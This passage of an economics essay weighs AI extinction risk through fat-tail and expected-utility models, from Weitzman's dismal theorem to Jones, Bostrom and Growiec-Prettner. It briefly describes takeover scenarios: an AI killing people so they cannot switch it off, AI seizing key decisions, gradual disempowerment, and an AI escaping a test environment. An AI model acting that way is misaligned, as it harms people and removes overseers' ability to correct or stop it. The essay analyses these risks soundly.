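Counting future generations strengthens the case for preventing extinction, but it does not support the dismal theorem. In Weitzman's model, the consumption floor D sets both the level at which people die and how bad extinction is. With η = 2 and λ = 2.58 million, the floor would be less than a two-millionth of today's consumption, and people would starve long before consumption fell that far. If they starve at 1 percent of today's consumption, however many descendants they might have had, an extra unit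 of consumption is never worth more than 10,000 present units to anyone alive. This limits the price of a sure unit, which the theorem requires to grow without limit.

### When the population changes

Weitzman's model tracks consumption per person but not the number of people. Millner called it absurd to consider consumption falling to zero without a change in population. He pointed out that such a model makes sense only under average utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the average utility of the people alive. He compared average utilitarianism with classical utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's utility, and with critical-level utilitarianism. The latter subtracts a fixed amount α from each person's utility before adding, so an extra life improves the world only if its utility is above α. In all three, a utility of zero means a life that is just worth living.

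An invented example with α = 20 shows how far apart the rules are.

| Outcome | Average | Classical | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people with utility 100 | 100 | 800 billion | 640 billion |
| 1 million people with utility 100 | 100 | 100 million | 80 million |
| 1 billion people with utility 10 | 10 | 10 billion | −10 billion |
| Extinction | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Under average utilitarianism, nothing is lost if all but a million people die and the survivors live as well as before. Extinction has no score, because nobody is left to average over. Classical utilitarianism avoids both problems but leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

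Millner preferred the critical-level rule, which avoids the repugnant conclusion. Disturbingly, though, the rule ranks an outcome with a billion people whose lives are worth living but fall short of α as worse than extinction, as the third row shows. Millner wanted α to be neither very large nor close to zero, and thought public debate should settle its value.

The critical-level rule also reduces the influence of the tail. It weights each outcome by the number of people alive, which approaches zero as consumption does. With η = 2, expected welfare stays finite if population eventually falls faster than in proportion to consumption. Millner thought this very likely but could not rule out the opposite, so he concluded that only a bounded utility function guarantees a finite answer.

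### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, or the same question again?

Pindyck thought that with a limit on the loss, an analyst can treat a catastrophe like any other insurance problem, weighing its probability and cost against the price of reducing the risk. If a threat is nearly existential and not wildly improbable, and people can do something about it, he thought they should act without waiting for a debate about utility functions.

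Weitzman replied that the result still depends on the cap, whether the cap is on utility or on temperature. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the standard utility function in all his models. He argued that if that function breaks down in extreme cases, Nordhaus's advice on climate policy also depends on an uncertain choice of function.

Which of them is right depends mainly on the probability. Suppose a policy costs 1 percent of consumption and removes a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction. It is worthwhile only if λ is above about 10,000, so the decision depends almost entirely on how much future generations count, and Weitzman's verdict holds. If the same policy removes a 5 percent risk, it is worthwhile for any λ above 0.2. If it removes only a tenth of that risk, the threshold rises to 2, which is still far below 100, Weitzman's figure for an individual life. At the probabilities that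 many AI researchers give, people whose values of λ differ by a factor of a thousand can therefore agree on the policy, provided that they agree on the probability and that the policy works.

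## Does the shape of the tail matter, or only the probability of disaster?

A probability, such as a 5 percent chance of disaster, describes a single event, while a fat tail describes a range of losses. The better fit for AI depends on how the harm would come about. Some people expect AI to turn out either very well or fatally, with little in between. Others expect harm of every size, from everyday losses to rare and enormous ones.

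### Two pictures of harm from AI

The essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value* rejects the first picture, in which someone soon builds an extremely powerful AI. If its makers have solved the alignment problem, meaning they can make the AI pursue the goals they intend, the result is close to utopia; otherwise, everyone dies. The distribution of outcomes is therefore bimodal, with one peak near the best possible future and the other near the worst.

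Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the fatal half of this story the decisive hypothesis and associates it with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips kills people so that they cannot switch it off. Intermediate outcomes are unlikely in this picture because every resource the AI gains helps it gain more, and nothing in the economy or the state can stop it partway.

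The essay predicts that the future will be a compromise between many parties, as the present is. By the time a dangerous AI arrived, weaker systems would already have changed the world and probably made it more resilient. An AI could also be superhuman at mathematics but not at everything else, and people might be able to trade with AI systems. Neither these brief arguments nor the two-peaked picture is supported by data.

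Kasirzadeh instead proposes the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more causes a collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, a cyberattack cuts power on three continents after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and job losses. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted the global economy. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible.

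A slow cause does not necessarily produce a continuous range of losses. The process Kasirzadeh describes ends in a collapse with no recovery, so its worst case is as all-or-nothing as a sudden takeover. Intermediate losses come only from disruptions that stop short of that collapse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes outcomes that are closer to a continuum. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, they gradually lose the influence that came from being needed, even if no AI plans a takeover. In the milder version, relative disempowerment, people stay rich but no longer decide what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

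In Weitzman's model, the second version would count as a fall in consumption towards the floor. The first would not count as a loss, because consumption might keep rising while people lost control of their future.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both gradual accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and resist, so the decline could stop or reverse at many points. Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which would weaken resistance. But Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict. If he is right, outcomes are more varied than either gradual account suggests, and some of the damage would come from people's reactions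 to AI.

Nobody has to choose just one picture. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Canadian parliamentarians that some scenarios are fantastically good, others are terrible, and many lie between them and extinction. A simple mixture combines a power law for ordinary incidents with a separate chance of total disaster. The expected number of events a year that cost more than x is then

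N · (x/m)^(−a) + p,

where N is the yearly number of incidents that cost at least m, a is the Pareto exponent and p is the yearly chance of an all-or-nothing catastrophe. As x grows, the first term shrinks and the second stays the same, so p eventually accounts for nearly all the risk.

### Records of losses

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A separate OECD monitor counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, as Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports. The two totals are so far apart that they clearly measure different things.

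A rising count also doesn't necessarily mean rising harm. The database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, but some came from editors working through older news coverage, including a large batch from Kosovo (Atherton, 2026).

Estimating the tail requires knowing the size of each loss, which is harder to establish than the number of incidents. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This was a small pilot, but if experts reading the same reports disagree this much, nobody can fit a reliable curve to their ratings.

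Cyberattacks and computer failures are better recorded because insurers have to pay for them. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit more than one organisation and found over 150. Four were known to have cost at least $1 billion, including the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024. Most insurance records do not give the full economic loss, so they used the number of victims instead, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. All four billion-dollar events were among the ten largest by this measure.

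The data plausibly fit a power law in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event five to seven times rarer, a Pareto exponent between 0.70 and 0.85. Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times larger than the biggest in their data about once in 206 years, costing $100 billion to $250 billion. They consider this manageable compared with other kinds of insurance.

Their exponent is more worrying than that conclusion suggests. When the exponent a is below 1, the average loss is infinite unless the largest event has a maximum size. There must be a maximum, since an event cannot have more victims than there are organisations, but the insurers' expected loss then depends on where it lies. This is Weitzman's problem with the cap in a much more ordinary setting.

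Losses from attacks on cryptocurrency systems are also highly concentrated. In the data behind *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80 percent of the losses. The paper reports a power-law exponent of 1.33 and takes a p-value below 0.001 to confirm the fit, but in the kind of test Henderson and colleagues use, a value that low counts against a power law. It is also unclear whether 1.33 describes the density, which would mean that a is 0.33 and the average loss is infinite, or the chance of exceeding a given loss, which would mean that a is 1.33 and the average is finite.

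### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the attackers used a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of engineers who worked on its digital wallets. Binance said it had replenished 98 percent of the affected token assets by the end of the month. Unless it recovered the stolen tokens, replenishing them only moved the loss to someone else.

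How much of the loss to blame on AI is disputed. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed "vibe coding", the practice of letting an AI model write software from a plain description. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, led with the fake job interview. Days before the company's account appeared, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported a commentator's view that the theft was the start of a wave of AI hacking.

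*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, handles such cases more clearly by defining the incremental loss as the loss with the AI system minus the loss that would have occurred without it. It requires analysts to state their assumptions about the loss without the system. If the attackers would have had a 50 percent chance of stealing the same amount without the AI tool, the expected incremental loss is half the total, or $3.17 billion. If they would have had a 90 percent chance, it is $634 million. Because so few losses of this size are on record, this assumption could noticeably change an estimate of the tail. *R-BED* also advises analysts who lack a defensible loss distribution to describe stress scenarios instead of publishing a tail figure.

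### From small incidents to the worst case

Henderson and colleagues extrapolate from small events to large ones by assuming that the same process produces both. This is reasonable if the same kind of flaw can affect ten companies or ten thousand. It is much less reasonable for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions one of the small incidents, in which an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. Even a large number of such incidents would not show how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

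Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the tail is extrapolated. Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents a year that each kill at least one person, and the death tolls follow a power law with tail exponent a. Over 75 years, the chance that one of them would kill 8 billion people is about 1 in 10 billion if a is 1.5, and 1 in 1,100 if a is 0.8. Both figures could be badly wrong if extinction would have a cause that plays no part in the smaller incidents.

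A record without catastrophes also does little to rule out a high risk of catastrophe from a separate, rarer cause. If none of n independent incidents was catastrophic, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible chance per incident at 3/n. The AI Incident Database has about 1,600 entries, so that limit is about 0.19 percent. At 362 incidents a year, it would still allow a catastrophe about every 18 months.

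Some small incidents are evidence about the worst case. An AI system that breaks out of a test environment has taken one of the steps required for a loss of control, even if it does little harm. Under the accumulative hypothesis, small incidents help cause the later collapse. In that case, they are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, and past losses may understate future ones because each disruption leaves society weaker.

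### When the exponent matters

The shape of the tail matters when losses can fall anywhere in a continuous range, because the tail exponent determines how much of the expected loss lies beyond any cut-off. It doesn't matter for an all-or-nothing catastrophe, where willingness to pay depends only on pλ once η is fixed.

Suppose every incident costs at least $10 million and the chance of a loss more than K times as large is K^(−a). If a is greater than 1, the average loss is a/(a − 1) times the minimum, which is $30 million for a = 1.5 and $15 million for a = 3. The share of the expected loss that comes from incidents above the cut-off is

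K^(1−a).

| Cut-off | Share of expected loss above it, a = 1.5 | Share of expected loss above it, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 32% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 0.01% |
| $10 billion | 3.2% | 1 in a million |
| $100 billion | 1% | 1 in 100 million |

An insurer that ignored incidents costing more than $1 billion would miss a tenth of its expected loss if the tail exponent a were 1.5, and almost nothing if a were 3. Henderson and colleagues' results imply an exponent of about 0.8. At that value, incidents above $100 billion would account for 78 percent of the expected loss, even if the insurer assumed that no incident could cost more than $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output.

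These shares count every dollar of loss equally. If harm instead grows with the square of the loss, because large losses leave people much poorer, the share above the cut-off becomes K^(2−a). With a = 3, losses above $100 million account for 10 percent of the harm instead of 1 percent. With a = 1.5, total harm is infinite, so the dispute about caps applies here too.

The mixture shows when these differences would affect a decision. Suppose 30 incidents a year cost at least $10 million each, and extinction is valued at $30 quadrillion, the figure *The Black Hole Case* calculated for the people alive in 2009. The table gives the total expected loss per year, again excluding incidents above $100 trillion when a = 0.8.

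| Yearly chance of extinction | a = 3 | a = 1.5 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.45 billion | $0.9 billion | $29 billion |
| 1 in a million | $30 billion | $31 billion | $59 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $300 billion | $301 billion | $329 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $30 trillion | $30 trillion | $30 trillion |

Without a separate chance of extinction, the fattest tail makes the expected loss more than 60 times as large as the thinnest. Once that chance reaches 1 in 100,000 a year, the tail exponent changes the total expected loss by less than 10 percent. Most published estimates of extinction risk from AI are far higher. The exponent still matters to insurers and others who have to cover mid-sized losses.

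The shape of the tail also matters if extinction is the far end of the same power law, because people would then have to infer p from a. This is why the chance of 8 billion deaths in the earlier example ranged from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1,100.

### Should the climate tail have driven policy?

*Climate sensitivity* (Roe and Bauman, 2012) asked a similar question about Weitzman's argument. It concluded that under common economic assumptions the fat tail of climate sensitivity should have little influence on policy, because extreme warming would take too long to arrive. The deep ocean absorbs heat for centuries before the surface reaches its final temperature, and the delay grows with the square of the sensitivity. If a planet with a sensitivity of 1.5°C takes 50 years to complete about 63 percent of its warming, one with a sensitivity of 15°C takes 5,000 years.

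Roe and Bauman calculated how temperatures would change over time after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide. In their most extreme case, the feedbacks were strong enough for runaway warming, yet reaching 6°C still took about 250 years. They then applied a steep damage function from Weitzman, in which people lose half their consumption at 6°C and 99 percent at 12°C. Willingness to pay stayed below 1 percent of consumption. With economic growth of 2 percent a year, people after 250 years would be 66 times as rich as today in the extreme case, compared with 141 times without climate damage.

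The results were very different when emissions rose until 2100. Median warming by then was 4°C, and willingness to pay was about 0.3 percent with Nordhaus's quadratic damage function and 40 percent with the steep one. Since the temperatures were the same in both calculations, the difference came entirely from the damage function. Roe and Bauman concluded that economists should worry less about 10 or 20°C of warming and more about what 3 to 6°C would do and whether economic growth could cushion the effects.

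This is a strong objection to treating the tail of climate sensitivity as the tail of human welfare, but a weaker one to Weitzman's theorem, because the theorem concerns consumption and Roe and Bauman themselves thought that damage and growth might also have fat tails. Their low figures also assume that the damage does not slow the economy's underlying growth of 2 percent.

The delay that produced those low figures may not apply to AI. At the 6 percent discount rate implied by Roe and Bauman's main assumptions, a loss in 250 years counts for about one three-millionth as much as the same loss today, while a loss in ten years counts for 55 percent as much.

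### A case for spending without a fat tail

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with a rough comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3 percent of those it infected or threatened. He doubts that 4 percent was the ideal amount, but the comparison suggests that a 1 percent risk from AI could justify substantial spending. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

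His model has a single catastrophe that either kills everyone or does not happen. People spend a share s of GDP each year for T years, after which the risk is realised. Its probability is

p(s) = p₀ · [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(Ts)],

where p₀ is the risk without any spending and φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove. The parameter ξ measures effectiveness, as the fraction of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate. The best s is the point where another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption.

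In the baseline, p₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both 0.5, T is ten years and η is 2. The remaining life of an average American is worth 180 years of consumption, and future generations are given no weight. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows what happens when one input changes.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
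|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. These averages are for planners who know their own inputs. A planner who does not know them has to choose one level of spending for all cases,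 and the best choice need not equal the average.

The results depend heavily on ξ, for which there is hardly any evidence. Jones's rough opening calculation assumes that spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by 0.01 percent, and gives about 1.8 percent of GDP. The full model's baseline assumes that the same increase lowers the risk by 0.275 percent. This more optimistic assumption accounts for much of the difference between 1.8 and 15.8 percent.

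With the other baseline inputs unchanged, the optimal level of spending is zero if the risk is below about 0.24 percent. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent would therefore justify no spending, although the formula for w implies that, with λ = 100, people would give up 11 percent of their consumption to remove that risk completely. The results differ because the formula values complete safety, while spending in Jones's model reduces the risk only by a small amount.

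The zero also comes partly from the equation he chose, in which the first dollars achieve little. Spending 0.01 percent of GDP a year for a decade removes only 0.07 percent of the removable risk. A precaution that removed 5 percent of that risk for the same price would be worth more than three times its cost, even at the sceptics' estimate. So the model is better evidence that large spending could be justified than that small spending could not.

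### Is a 5 percent chance a tail?

When a reader described 4°C of warming by 2100 as a fat-tail outcome, Bauman disagreed on his website, Stand-Up Economist, because 4°C was the median in his own projection. Many people who worry about AI likewise object to calling disaster a tail outcome, because disaster is what they expect. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people will very probably die unless governments stop the industry. Even if the risk is only 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, people insure against risks of that size in ordinary life.

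A related complaint concerns Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* criticises people who dismiss all work on existential risk because some of its supporters have argued from absurdly small probabilities. But even when disaster is likely, the case for a particular action depends on the probability that it will prevent the disaster, a point made in a discussion of *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* and the same issue as Jones's ξ. If a policy removes a thousandth of a 5 percent risk, that probability is 1 in 20,000.

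Others reply that the estimates are too uncertain to use this way. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a probability needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer can look at accidents among similar drivers, but nobody has comparable cases for extinction caused by AI.

Bates points out in *Dissolving AI Risk* that most models of an AI catastrophe require several things to go wrong in turn, and that multiplying uncertain probabilities makes very low risks more common than very high ones. Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent. The average risk is 6.25 percent. But the risk is below 1 percent in 11 of the 16 possible combinations, and about two-thirds of the average comes from the one combination in which it is 66 percent.

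The example has something like a tail, but it consists of different possible probabilities of the same loss. If a policy works equally well in every combination, only the average probability matters, unless society can find out which combination is true before acting.

The lack of a reference class is a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 5 percent and to check whether a policy would still be worthwhile at 0.5 percent, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero. In Jones's baseline, a government that spends nothing is acting as if the risk were below 0.24 percent, an estimate that also lacks a reference class.

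## Do the possible benefits of AI offset the bad tail?

Economists can estimate what it would cost to give up the cheap energy from fossil fuels, but nobody can put a firm limit on what the world would lose by giving up advanced AI. Some economists think AI could raise economic growth from about 2 percent a year to 10 or even 30 percent, and it might also cure the diseases that kill most people. The distribution of outcomes may therefore have an extreme tail on the good side too.

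### A ceiling on utility

The good and bad tails are asymmetric because utility falls much more when consumption shrinks than it rises when consumption grows by the same factor. With η = 2, Weitzman's utility function is 1 + λ − 1/C, which equals λ at today's consumption of C = 1. Dividing consumption by a hundred lowers utility by 99, while multiplying it by a hundred raises utility by only 0.99, and no further growth can raise utility above 1 + λ.

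Suppose AI would bring either extinction, with probability p, or unlimited consumption. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p)(1 + λ) is greater than λ, which means that

p < 1/(1 + λ).

The largest acceptable risk is about 1 percent when λ = 100 and 0.1 percent when λ = 1,000. For any η above 1, the limit is 1/(1 + (η − 1)λ), so higher risk aversion lowers it.

The ceiling disappears when η is 1 or less. When η is 1, utility is logarithmic, λ + ln C. The table shows the largest acceptable risk of extinction for different gains in consumption, with λ = 100.

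| Consumption rises | η = 0.5 | η = 1 (log) | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.1% | 2.3% | 0.89% | 0.49% |
| 100 times | 15% | 4.4% | 0.98% | 0.50% |
| 1 million times | 95% | 12% | 0.99% | 0.50% |
| Without limit | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% | 0.99% | 0.50% |

With η = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption justifies nine-tenths of the risk that unlimited wealth would. With log utility, the good tail matters more, but the acceptable risk still rises slowly with consumption. Consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 3 × 10^43 before a 50 percent risk was acceptable.

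When η is below 1, utility has a lower limit at zero consumption and no upper limit, so the good tail can dominate. If the logarithm of consumption has a power-law tail on the good side, expected utility is infinite, and a planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. This result is the mirror image of the dismal theorem and just as hard to believe. Most estimates of η are above 1. The column for η = 0.5 also requires an odd view of death, since a living person who consumes nothing has a utility of 98, compared with zero for a dead person.

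### How much risk is faster growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024) quantifies this choice. In its simpler model, society decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones called the risk figures "completely made up" and deliberately chose a growth rate favorable to AI.

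The planner should keep the AI running until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the ratio of the growth rate to the risk, which is 10 here. Jones put the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

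How fast a year of life becomes more valuable depends on η. With log utility, its value is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. The planner stops the AI when this value reaches 10, which happens only when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 percent. With η = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent. The planner then stops after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. With η = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent.

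If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on, even with log utility.

Poorer people would accept more risk. With η = 2, a year of life at half the US level of consumption is worth only 2.5 years of consumption. People at that level would want to run the AI for about five years even at a yearly risk of 2 percent. That would expose everyone to a 10 percent chance of extinction, including Americans who would rather not run it at all.

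In Jones's second model, AI is a single gamble that either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth, in the extreme case making consumption unlimited straight away. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table shows the largest risk the planner would accept, first if AI changes only consumption and then if it also cuts the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent.

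| η | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The 7.1 percent for unlimited consumption at η = 2 is well above the 1 percent from Weitzman's function, although the curve is the same, because the two calculations compare different things. Weitzman's λ of 100 puts the value of a whole life at about 100 years of consumption, so the formula 1/(1 + λ) in effect weighs a whole life against one year of unlimited wealth. Jones weighs each year of life against consumption in that same year. Putting his value of 6 into the formula gives 1/7, or 14 percent, and accounting for the growth people would have had without AI halves this to 7.1 percent. The 1 percent limit is therefore too strict for a gain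 that lasts.

Jones's approach also changes how future generations affect the calculation. Counting more of them increases both the loss from extinction and the gain from success, which would make them rich. Giving more weight to the distant future still lowers the acceptable risk, because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway. When Jones reduced the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for unlimited consumption at η = 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent.

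### Longer lives

Halving the death rate has such a large effect because the ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption in each year but not the value of extra years. If people live twice as long and every year counts equally, a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. With the lower discount rate, Jones's limit rises to 91 percent for η = 2. In its summary of his 2023 lecture, the Princeton lecture series Markus' Academy (2025) describes the tradeoff as "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption.

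These results assume that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledged that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. The planner also credits AI with all the gains in lifespan. If ordinary medicine would have produced some of those gains a few decades later, AI deserves credit only for producing them sooner.

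Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, went further by counting only people who are alive now. He compared superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching the AI then raises life expectancy if

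(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any extinction risk p below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent assumes that every century of someone's life is equally valuable, even the thirteenth. Bostrom's later models discount future years and let each additional year count for less. At a discount rate of 3 percent, with constant death rates before and after the launch, the limit falls to 44 percent. He also used a curvature of 0.26 for the value of extra years. Because this is below 1, the value of a life has no ceiling as the life gets longer, and without discounting the limit would still be 93 percent. Much of the disagreement over these figures is therefore the earlier question about η, applied to years of life instead of consumption.

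Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called the accelerationism he saw in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told critics that he would not defend the paper's stance as correct, all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. The concession matters because the loss from extinction is far more than 40 years per person once future generations count.

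### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reached a much stricter conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They divide the future according to four questions: whether AI that can do every economically valuable task arrives, whether it takes over the main decisions, whether its goals conflict with human welfare, and, if they do not at first, whether people would be unable to correct them later. With probabilities p₁ to p₄ for these events, the chance of doom is

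p₁ p₂ [p₃ + (1 − p₃) p₄].

If each probability is 50 percent, the result is 19 percent.

Doom from AI may not be immediate. An AI might ignore human needs altogether, pursue a goal that leaves out something people need to survive, such as fresh water, or value something deadly to them. In other scenarios, the side effects of growth build up until they become lethal, or the AI stops working after people have come to depend on it.

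The planner compares 1.75 percent growth without a takeover to growth after one, which is 30 percent in the main case. The table shows the largest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept at a discount rate of 3 percent.

| η | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk below 100% |
| 1 (log) | 45% |
| 1.5 (main case) | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 1 in 87,000 |

In the main case, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly risk kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would reject the AI altogether.

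The gap between these results and Jones's comes mainly from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an average American, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year, far too low to live on. This low minimum makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption when η is 1.5, and about 47,000 years when η is 2. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as in Jones, the same growth and discount rates would give an acceptable risk of about 16 percent for η = 1.5 and 8 percent for η = 2. The extreme caution therefore results from where they set the minimum, and η alone does not explain it.

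They also assume that very fast growth requires an AI takeover, because human decisions would otherwise slow the economy down. If AI under human control could raise growth to 5 or 10 percent, a takeover would add less growth and justify less risk.

Growiec and Prettner then asked how much consumption the planner would give up to make the AI safe. Even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption that grows by 30 percent a year increases eightfold in about seven years. People would start at an eighth of today's consumption, but would reach each later level about seven years later than they otherwise would. To remove a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk of extinction after 50 years, the planner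 would give up about 25 percent.

Growiec and Prettner concluded that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But their figures, like the earlier formula for willingness to pay, measure only the value of complete safety.

### Can growth buy safety?

All these models assume that a world without advanced AI is safe, or at least that AI doesn't change the other dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops that assumption and argues that faster technological progress often lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, even if it raises the risk for a while.

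One reason is that society spends less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose a stage of technology carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe a year. The total risk is about 10 percent if society takes 100 years to pass through it, and about 5 percent if it takes 50. The other reason is that richer people will give up more consumption for safety. In Jones's example with η = 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption. The yearly risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist who proposed a similar path for inequality.

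In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety. But as Growiec and Prettner describe the model, humanity survives in the long run only if the share of output that people consume falls towards zero fast enough, with the rest going to safety. Consumption can still rise if output grows faster than that share shrinks.

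Critics of a 2020 version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, doubted that a real society would behave this way. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a participant relayed Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats safety as one decision by the whole world. But companies and countries compete, and each bears only part of the harm it might cause. The later versions include the caveat that severe enough policy failures can reverse the result, which partly answers the objection.

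*Summary: High risk, low reward* presents another objection, from the philosopher David Thorstad. He argued that the early model ties risk to consumption, but new technology is the more plausible source of the worst dangers. The 2024 version of the model ties risk to the level of technology instead.

The argument applies less well to AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result is about progress that speeds up evenly across all fields. Speeding up AI while safety research continues at its old pace could raise the total risk. Faster progress also helps only with dangers that accumulate over time, by shortening exposure to them. If the main risk comes from switching on a new kind of AI for the first time, doing so sooner doesn't reduce that risk and may leave less time to make the system safe.

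### Many catastrophes and a bonanza

If AI can prevent other disasters, its benefits include more than wealth and health. But as Pindyck's example of twelve catastrophes showed, nobody can simply add up the amounts people would pay to prevent each disaster on its own. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, worked out a rule for choosing which ones to prevent. Suppose people would give up a share w of consumption to avert a catastrophe, and averting it would cost a share τ. For η = 2, Martin and Pindyck convert these into a benefit B and a cost K in units of utility:

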